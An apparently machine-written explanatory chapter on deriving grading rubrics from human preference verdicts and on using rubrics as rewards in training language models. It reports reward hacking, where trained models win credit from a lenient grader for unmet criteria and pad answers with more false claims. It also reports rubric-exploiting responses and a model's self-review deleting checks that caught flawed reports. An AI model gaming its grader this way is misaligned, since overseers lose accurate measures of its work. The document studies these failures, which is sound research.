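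## Deriving criteria from verdicts already given

A few hundred comparisons may show what the winning answers have in common, even though a single comparison does not show why one answer won. A researcher can therefore start from the verdicts and look for criteria that reproduce them.

The researcher collects pairs of outputs in which a grader preferred one. A person or a program then proposes features that might distinguish the preferred outputs from the others, and scores every pair on each feature. A program finds the feature weights that best fit the grader's verdicts. Finally, the researcher uses those weights to predict verdicts on pairs that were not used to choose the features or fit the weights.

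### A worked example with one feature

Suppose Ruth has compared 200 pairs of explanations. In 80 pairs, only one of the two opens with a household object, and she preferred that one 60 times. Let z be 1 if only answer A opens this way, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both do or neither does. The formula is

probability of preferring A = σ(βz) = 1/(1 + exp(−βz)).

When z is 1, the probability should be 60/80, or 0.75. The odds are then 0.75/0.25 = 3, and β is the log of the odds, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Opening with a household object adds 1.10 to the log-odds that Ruth prefers an answer, which multiplies the odds by 3. If an answer's other features gave it a 40 percent chance of winning, the household object would raise its odds from 2/3 to 2 and its chance to 67 percent.

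For the other 120 pairs, z is 0, so the formula does no better than chance. It gets about 60 of these 120 pairs right and 60 of the 80, or about 60 percent overall.

Features need to be tested on new pairs because some fit the old ones by luck. If a researcher tries 100 worthless features on 80 pairs, and each feature distinguishes the two outputs in every pair, about five of them will match the verdict at least 48 times. Most of these would do no better than chance on new verdicts.

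### Features found by a program

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find the features. The program turns each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and learns to describe the difference with 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies this description to new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the program's numbers.

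The analysis covered seven collections of preferences, leaving out requests with an objectively correct answer. The formula also included the difference in length, so that a feature would not get credit merely for occurring in longer responses. Its predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that the formula favours response A more strongly in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that response B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural network trained to predict the verdicts directly. A few features that people can read therefore achieved about two thirds of the network's improvement over guessing.

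Some annotators had written down why they preferred a response. A language model matched 60 percent of these explanations to at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33 percent for features that did not apply. This is encouraging, though the reasons people give are not always what led to their choice.

The method can only find features on which the outputs differ. If every ice answer gets the physics right, the fit gives correctness no weight, however much Ruth cares about it. Annotators for two of the collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions, but the method found different features in each. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with different values, so they differed more in content.

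Pooled weights can also misrepresent individual graders. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

### Giving the recovered criteria to a grader

A researcher can also write the recovered criteria as a rubric for an AI grader to apply, instead of adding up weighted features. Findeis and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that helps a language model reproduce the recorded verdicts. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges outputs using principles written in advance. *Democratic ICAI* adds a debate between AI personas about each comparison to collect competing explanations, which a model then summarizes.

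Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) argue in *PReMISE* that researchers should test the grader and the rubric together. The same model with two different rubrics is in effect two graders. For example, a grader with a vague rubric about being helpful, factual and clear might give a high score to a fluent reply with an invented 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

The paper's own method uses a model to list 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each of 1,000 pairs, then merges similar differences into about 20 criteria. The table compares this method with three others. Auto-Rubric also learns from preferences, while AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task without using preferences. The accuracies are averages over four collections and three AI graders, on pairs the methods had not used.

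| Method | Average number of criteria | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 68.7% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before selection | 20 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 20 | 68.6% |

The selection step removes criteria that often distinguish the two responses in a pair but don't predict which one won. Brevity is a typical example, because one response is nearly always shorter, but the shorter one may win only half the time.

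AgentEval's result suggests that much of this accuracy comes from what the grader already knows about people's preferences. With the smallest of the three graders, Qwen3-32B, even the improved PReMISE rubric did worse than no rubric. Roy and colleagues also predicted verdicts from a weighted sum of criterion scores, without letting a grader reach its own verdict. Inverse Constitutional AI then got about 61 percent right, so some of its 67.5 percent probably came from the grader's judgement. (The two averages weight the collections differently, so the comparison is rough.)

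The audit also covers how well each criterion is written, how consistently graders apply it, and how easily a response can exploit it. To test exploitability, one model wrote responses meant to score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another judged whether they had done so. These attacks succeeded 46.4 percent of the time against the original PReMISE rubrics. Edits such as score caps and explicit exceptions reduced this to 36.0 percent and hardly changed the agreement between graders. The true rates may be lower, because human annotators confirmed only 73 percent of the exploits that the second model identified. Selecting criteria for their fit to preferences, without these edits, reduced the rate only to 43.2 percent, so a rubric that predicts people's verdicts on ordinary responses can still be easy to exploit.

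*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to images. For each recorded preference, a model writes up to five rubrics that explain it, then discards any that do not lead it back to the same preference. A rubric could pass this test by fitting only that one verdict, for instance by praising a blue sky that only the preferred picture has. Results on separate benchmarks are stronger evidence. A combined rubric raised AI graders' agreement with people on these benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. GPT-5's agreement, for example, rose from 72.4 to 76.1 percent on one of them.

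### Criteria for close pairs

The plodding and elegant answers about ice both passed every check in the original rubric because the checks described only an adequate answer. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) think that rubrics written by language models often fail for this reason. They tested a single grader, GPT-OSS-120B, with different rubrics on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs chosen because their superficial features tend to mislead graders.

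| Rubric | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the grader for each request | 59.0% |
| Learned from preferences | 82.8% |
| Written by people for each request | 83.1% |

To learn criteria, their method shows a model a preferred and a rejected response and has it propose criteria that tell the two apart. These go into a shared bank. A small network then selects six criteria for each request, without access to the responses, and the grader compares the responses on each one. The overall result is

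F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x)wᵢzᵢ,

where αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to request x, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is positive if the first response does better on it. The training procedure looks for pairs in which F favours the wrong response or only barely favours the right one. It then searches for new criteria that would separate those pairs, and for plausible but worse responses that the current criteria would miss. The name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier in which the borderline examples determine the boundary.

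The learned criteria scored 83.8 percent on safety, compared with 92.5 percent for people's rubrics. The nearly equal totals also don't show that the two kinds of rubric contain the same criteria, since graders can choose the same winner for different reasons. A grader with no rubric would presumably make fewer mistakes on pairs with fewer misleading features, so a rubric would have less room to improve the results.

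### Whether the grader accepts the criterion

If length gets a large weight in the fit, Ruth may say that she was rewarding thoroughness and the longer answers happened to be more thorough. The researcher can test this by adding a feature such as "Explains why freezing makes water take up more room". If the weight on length then falls to nearly zero, length probably had a large weight only because the longer answers tended to include that explanation. But if the longer answer in every pair is also the one with the explanation, the fit can't separate the two features, and someone has to write short answers that include the explanation or long ones that don't.

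Movva and colleagues found a more surprising example in Community Alignment. Responses that emphasized sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower than others. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. "Do not mention sustainability" would predict these verdicts well, but it would be a bad criterion for a request about how to insulate a house. "Stay on the subject of the request" is a better explanation of the same verdicts.

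*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a criterion by editing answers. To test "Opens with a bottle", for example, a model writes an answer about ice that opens with a bottle, then removes the bottle with as few changes as possible. The edited version may be worse only because the rest of the answer relied on the bottle. So a model also writes the best answer it can without a bottle, perhaps starting with an iceberg, and then adds a bottle to it. The method keeps the criterion only if a grader prefers the version with the bottle both times. Here, the second comparison would probably rule it out. However, the grader is another language model and the method uses no human verdicts, so a criterion could pass because it matches that model's preferences.

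Tests like these can show whether a feature improves an answer in a grader's eyes, but not whether the criterion has the grader's reflective endorsement, meaning that the grader would accept it as a reason after seeing it. Ruth might endorse thoroughness and reject length, and then reconsider the verdicts in which a padded answer had won.

A bad criterion can sound sensible, so endorsement isn't enough by itself. *Rubrics on Trial* tested this by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from existing benchmarks and having models identify the better rubric. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40 percent of the time when it read only the rubrics, and 91 percent of the time when it compared responses written to satisfy each rubric. People may be better than a language model at spotting a bad criterion by reading it, but Ruth should still look at some answers that a criterion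 would reward before she accepts it.

A researcher may also reject a criterion that graders used. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and users often preferred unsafe responses to appropriate refusals. Movva and colleagues reversed the verdicts on the 1,000 pairs in which this pattern was strongest and retrained a scoring model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), with no loss in other areas. But the researchers chose the new standard themselves, and nobody asked the users whether they stood by their original choices.

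### Criteria that change during grading

Deriving criteria from verdicts assumes that all the verdicts reflect the same standard. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described a problem with this assumption that they called criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks and compare them with their own grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new criteria when they saw unexpected mistakes, and reinterpreted old ones.

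Drift in a grader's standard can be an improvement. Ruth may not think about ambiguous pronouns until one confuses her in the fortieth explanation. She then notices ambiguity in later answers, but she ignored it in her first 39 verdicts, so a single set of weights fitted to all her verdicts would make her seem to care about it only a little. She could regrade some early answers, mixed with new ones so that she doesn't know which are which. If her verdicts on the early answers change in the same direction, her standard has probably shifted. If they change at random, she is probably just inconsistent.

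### When a model revises its own rubric

Asgari and colleagues examined changes that a language model made to a rubric by reviewing its own checks, without seeing any verdicts. They again used their invented cloud systems, this time with 36 correct and 72 flawed reports. In each of four rounds, the model looked for ambiguities, gaps, checks that another grader might misread, and flaws that no check would catch.

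One starting point was the researcher's hand-written rubric, which passed 97.2 percent of correct reports. That share fell to 5.6 percent in one run with Claude Opus 5.5, 11.1 percent in a second run, and 63.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model mostly added requirements that a report recommend a repair, although the task was only to find the problems.

Another starting point was a rubric that a model had already revised using labelled reports. The model's first draft had passed only 5.6 percent of correct reports. The researchers showed the model 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail", along with the draft's verdicts on them. After one revision, the rubric passed over 80 percent of correct reports and still caught every flawed report it had caught before. It no longer required reports to recommend repairs, and it included a new open check on whether a report mentioned every other real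 weakness.

Self-review then undid much of the second improvement. Opus deleted the open check for nearly every system and called it vague in one note. Before that, the rubric had caught every report that omitted a real problem outside the planned scenario. After four rounds, it caught 25 percent of them in one run and 8.3 percent in the other. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of the problems it expected, which did not help with unexpected ones.

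Across 12 runs with three Claude models, self-review deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report. Neither rubric got worse when the model could only delete or merge checks, probably because it could not add requirements of its own.

The researchers had planted the problems in these reports and supplied the labels themselves. The same thing happened with human labels on RAGTruth, the collection of responses checked against their sources. After one revision based on labels, the share of faithful responses that passed rose from 42.9 to 71.4 percent. One round of self-review reduced it to 46.4 percent, partly by reinstating strict requirements about minor details that the annotators had not enforced.

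To preserve what had been learned from the labels, Asgari and colleagues tried treating each revision like a proposed change to a computer program. Their strictest procedure prevents a model from deleting or rewriting checks that came from people or labels. It also uses labelled examples to block the deletion of any check that catches an error the others miss, and the addition of any check that rejects a correct output. Of the ten runs in which a model could do more than delete or merge checks, the procedure kept nine within five percentage points of their starting quality. It failed in the other run because Sonnet had rewritten a protected check so heavily that the procedure treated it as a new one.

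On RAGTruth, the same procedure kept the pass rate for faithful responses at 71.4 percent. On SummEdits, a collection of human-labelled summaries, it prevented only about half the loss. Labels had improved the rubrics initially, while change control mainly stopped later revisions from making them worse. Both results come from Claude models and fairly small samples, so other models might drift in different directions.

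### Circularity and reflective equilibrium

If Ruth derives criteria from her verdicts and then uses them to correct those verdicts, she seems to be arguing in a circle. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a similar circle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He held that people justify an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, they can revise the rule or reject the inference. John Rawls applied this idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used "reflective equilibrium" to mean the state in which a person's principles and considered judgements fit together after such adjustments.

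One difference from mere circularity is that Ruth can revise either the check or the verdict when they conflict. Her check "States each fact only once" conflicts with her approval of the answer for seven-year-olds, and she has a good reason to keep the verdict and change the check. When the same check counts against a padded answer that she had liked for its length, she may decide that her verdict was wrong. If she always changed the check, her rubric would only summarize her preferences, but she must sometimes keep the verdict, or no answer could count as evidence against the check.

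The verdicts that support a criterion must also be independent of it. Suppose Ruth regrades her old pairs with the check in front of her and finds that 95 percent of her verdicts now agree with it. This is poor evidence for the check, because seeing it may have influenced her verdicts. New verdicts from Ruth or Tom, given without looking at the rubric, would be better evidence.

Asgari and colleagues' experiments show that a rubric can agree with its tests and still be wrong when the same model wrote both. They had a model write test reports for its own rubric and record the verdict each should receive. A grader using the rubric agreed with 71 or 72 of the 72 verdicts in every round, but the rubric still failed nearly every correct report in the researchers' own set of 36 labelled reports. The model had included advice on repairs in the reports it meant to pass, so its tests contained the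 same mistake as its rubric. The researchers' set could expose this mistake because its labels did not depend on the model's idea of a good report.

Independent verdicts can still share a bias. In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails. Some might still accept it after comparing it with their own inferences, and they would then be in reflective equilibrium but wrong about coins. Similarly, if Ruth and Tom both overrate long answers, Tom's new verdicts will confirm the criterion that a researcher derived from Ruth's.

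Rawls later distinguished a wide reflective equilibrium, which also has to fit relevant theories and arguments. For the ice request, evidence about readers could serve as this further check. If people without a science background explain the split bottle just as well after reading a short answer as after a long one, Ruth has a reason to stop rewarding length, even though she and Tom both favoured longer answers in their verdicts. She would learn much less from a test of understanding about whether an answer is elegant.

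## What happens to criteria when models are trained to meet them

So far, Ruth's criteria have been used to grade answers without affecting how anyone writes them. A developer can also use a rubric to train the model that writes the answers. The model then changes in whatever way raises its score, which may not be what the rubric's author intended.

### From rubric to reward

Training repeats four steps for each request.

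1. The model writes several answers to the same request without seeing the rubric.
2. An AI grader applies the criteria to each answer.
3. A program combines the results into one reward for each answer, often with the same weighted sum that benchmarks use.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

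A common algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where Rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that request. Here are the advantages if a model wrote four of the earlier ice answers and a grader used the original rubric.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
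|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| B: plain words about icebergs, no cause | 0.58 | 0 |
| A: correct cause, too long, unexplained terms | 0.42 | −0.65 |
| Flawed: correct cause, one false statement | 0.33 | −0.97 |

The algorithm discourages A and the flawed answer, which both give the correct cause, but not B, which never explains why ice floats. This mistake in the weights would misrank some answers on a benchmark, and in training it also affects what the model writes next.

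### Gains from rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific requests. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The small model wrote 16 answers to each request, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained using GPT-4o-mini's overall scores from 1 to 10. It also scored up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

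In that version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which worked better overall than adding up separate checks. The criteria therefore improved an overall judgement without replacing it. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the gain there could come from learning what this grader scores highly, a problem the multiple-choice result doesn't have.

Some of the benefit came from the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

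| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when neither method had a reference answer, but only 4.2 when both did.

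*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with everyday requests. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 requests and graded two responses to each. The researchers kept the pairs that differed most on some item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the higher-scoring response. They compared this method with using the same grader without a checklist, and with using Skywork, a reward model, which is a network that learns from preferences to give each response one overall score.

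| Source of the reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses meet stated requirements, which is close to what the checklists rewarded. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's responses win comparisons, and Skywork did better on both. The clearest evidence for the checklists is that the same grader gave worse results on all four tests without them.

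Rubric rewards can also improve creative writing. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts. Its average score on a fixed set of measures rose from 63.7 to 72.0 out of 100 when each request had its own rubric, and to 72.8 when each type of video had one. Training the model to imitate existing scripts lowered its score to 44.0.

### Why a criterion can stop being evidence of quality

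Suppose an answer's score S is its quality Q plus an independent error E, and both are normally distributed with mean 0. If an answer has score s, its expected quality is

E[Q | S = s] = s × σ²_Q / (σ²_Q + σ²_E),

where σ²_Q and σ²_E are the variances of quality and error. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 units above average is, on average, only 1 unit better. This follows from symmetry, because quality and error have the same distribution and must add up to 2, so each contributes 1 on average.

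If a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1, the best score among 16 answers averages about 2.5, but that answer's quality averages 1.25. Choosing directly by quality would give an average of 1.77. Halving the error variance would raise quality's expected share of a high score from a half to two thirds.

This explains why improvements are smaller than scores suggest, but not why training could make answers worse, because in this model a higher score always means higher expected quality. The model assumes that scores are equally informative at every level, whereas *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training depends on the reward's accuracy among the best answers. The ice rubric, for example, separates the flawed answer from the good ones but doesn't distinguish the plodding answer from the elegant one.

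Training also produces new answers, whereas selection only chooses among existing ones. In 60 of 80 pairs, Ruth preferred the explanation that opened with a household object. Suppose the writers had used an object only when they knew one that helped. If a developer rewards every answer that opens with an object, the model may learn to include one even when it explains nothing. Ruth's 75 percent preference rate is then no longer a good guide, because the writers had a different reason for including the object. Sibley argued that a thing could have all the features typical of elegance without being elegant, and training on those features can make such cases common.

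### Graders that credit unmet criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the grader's mistakes from omissions in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific requests, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. GPT-4o-mini's grades matched those of a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched the panel's on 92 percent of criteria in both fields.

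At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met were rejected by the whole panel, weighted by importance. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise.

The share could rise partly because the model runs out of real improvements, even if the grader makes no more mistakes than before. But with the weaker grader, the medical model's HealthBench score also fell after peaking at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

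The grader made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports more extreme mistakes, in which graders gave high scores for information that was missing entirely. Training rewards rose while a stronger panel's scores on the same kind of rubric fell.

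Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with Qwen3-8B in *Rubric Dropout*. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the score from the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, rose to 72 percent, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 were just too strict by a constant amount, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have fallen while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

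To remedy this, they leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one criterion for a reward every time. The table gives Claude's scores.

| Training | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half omitted | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half omitted | 69.8% | 57.4% |

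Omitting criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping training at the peak would have given better results than either method achieved later. Some of the decline in science may have come from the length limit, since every late response from the model trained with the full rubric reached it and may have been incomplete. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 percent in medicine).

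To find the peak, a developer needs a better grader than the one used in training, at least for occasional tests. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that doesn't require this grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without it. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the difference tracks how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a quality that the rubric leaves out.

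### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader can reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare responses from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel used the rubrics, it chose the trained model's responses on 85.8 percent of requests. Without the rubrics, it chose the original model's responses on 78.4 percent.

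The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what had changed.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6 percent was on avoiding faults or making true claims. During training, the share of the first group of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second group fell slightly. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. These trends fit the explanation that the rubrics rewarded additions and rarely penalized the faults that came with them, but the researchers did not test this by changing the rubrics.

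Doctors did not judge which responses were better, and each setting had only one training run. The panel also rated conciseness separately, which may have made it harsher towards long responses. Still, although this model kept improving on HealthBench, whose criteria also mostly reward content, the judges again preferred the original model when they compared the two models' HealthBench responses without a rubric. A model can therefore improve on a second rubric as well as the first while both rubrics miss the same faults.

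The evidence that adding penalties helps is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues found that the score was 37.2 percent with or without criteria about common pitfalls. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter. In the checklist experiment, early versions of the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and without excess. They had the advantage of having already seen the fault, so they did not have to guess which mistake to address.

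### Criteria that every answer already meets

A criterion can also be correct, and correctly applied, but no longer help the model improve. If all 16 ice answers state the correct cause, each gets 5 points for it, and those points cancel when GRPO subtracts the average reward.

In *RARE*, Tian and colleagues replace such criteria during training. The model writes eight scripts for a request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one about a remaining difference between the scripts. The grader then scores the scripts again. All other criteria stay the same, including any that every script fails, since those may describe something the model still has to learn.

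In one example, all eight scripts contained every requested element. The new criterion was whether the final revelation explained the earlier clues. In one script, the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure. This left the supernatural events unexplained, so the script's score on this criterion fell to zero.

The researchers compared new criteria that described faults, new criteria that described merits, and a mixture.

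| Rubric for each request | Average script score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements describe merits | 73.96 |
| Mixture | 74.63 |
| Replacements describe faults | 75.80 |

Fault-based replacements gain 3.82 points over fixed rubrics for each request and 2.99 over fixed rubrics for each type of video. This result may differ from Gunjal and colleagues' result on pitfalls because here GPT-5.4 was given the current scripts and could name faults they actually contained. That explanation is tentative, since the tasks also differ.

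GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also scored the final scripts, so the replacements and the scores could reflect the same idea of a good script. The researchers therefore asked five doctoral students in computer science to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. Three students rated each pair, and the majority preferred the script from fault-based training in 38 pairs and the one from fixed rubrics in 13. The other nine were ties or unresolved. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives fault-based training a win rate of 70.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60.0 to 80.8.

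This is better evidence than another AI grader's score, though screenwriters might have judged the scripts differently. The benefit was smaller on two other collections of writing and general tasks, where scores rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5.

Removing a criterion that every answer meets also carries a risk, because the model could later stop meeting it without losing any reward. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely satisfied the old requirements, but two passes through the training data may be too few for the model to get much worse at meeting them.

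### Rewards from comparisons

Another way to restore a difference between answers is to compare them. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a model list the differences between two answers and write weighted criteria about those differences. A grader then gives each criterion a score vₖ from −2, if the first answer is much worse, to 2, if it is much better. With weights wₖ, the result is

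s = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ.

Suppose the new criteria for comparing the plodding and elegant ice answers are memorability, with a weight of 2, and directness, with a weight of 1. If the elegant answer scores 2 for memorability and −1 for directness, the weighted average is (4 − 1)/3 = 1 in its favour. Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the method picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. Separate pass-or-fail checks cover requirements such as length and correct code, and an answer that fails one can lose points or be excluded.

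Jia and colleagues report better results than other methods on four preference benchmarks, and steady gains when the system replaced a reward model in training. The benchmarks are weak evidence about training because they use ready-made responses. In the checklist experiment, Skywork identified the better response in 89.9 percent of difficult chat pairs, compared with 80.7 percent for checklists, but the model trained with checklists followed instructions better than the one trained with Skywork. Comparisons within a group also can't show that the whole group is worse than earlier groups.

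### Overall verdicts as a test and as a reward

A developer can detect such a decline by having graders that were not used in training judge the answers without the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes such a test for a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them. The system's rubric score was bound to rise, since it was trained to raise that score. Two graders not used in the reward also gave the trained system's answers higher scores. However, one of them was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, which might miss subtler faults.

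Using overall verdicts as the reward doesn't avoid the problem. When Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained against reward models in 2023, optimizing beyond a certain point lowered the score from a separate reference model, as *RubricArmor* (2026) explains. A grader kept out of training is therefore useful as a test, partly because the model has not learned to score well on it. A developer who starts training on its verdicts needs another test.

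Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, used overall comparisons to train models to play characters. They were concerned that rewarding preferences alone would lead a model to repeat a few successful patterns, so they added a reward for answers that differ in meaning from others to the same request. They also reduced the preference reward for long winners, so that an answer twice as long as the shortest winner gets half as much. Both adjustments use features that a program can measure, so the reward doesn't rely on overall comparisons alone. The models' answers to a request fell into about 30 percent more distinct groups than with ordinary GRPO.
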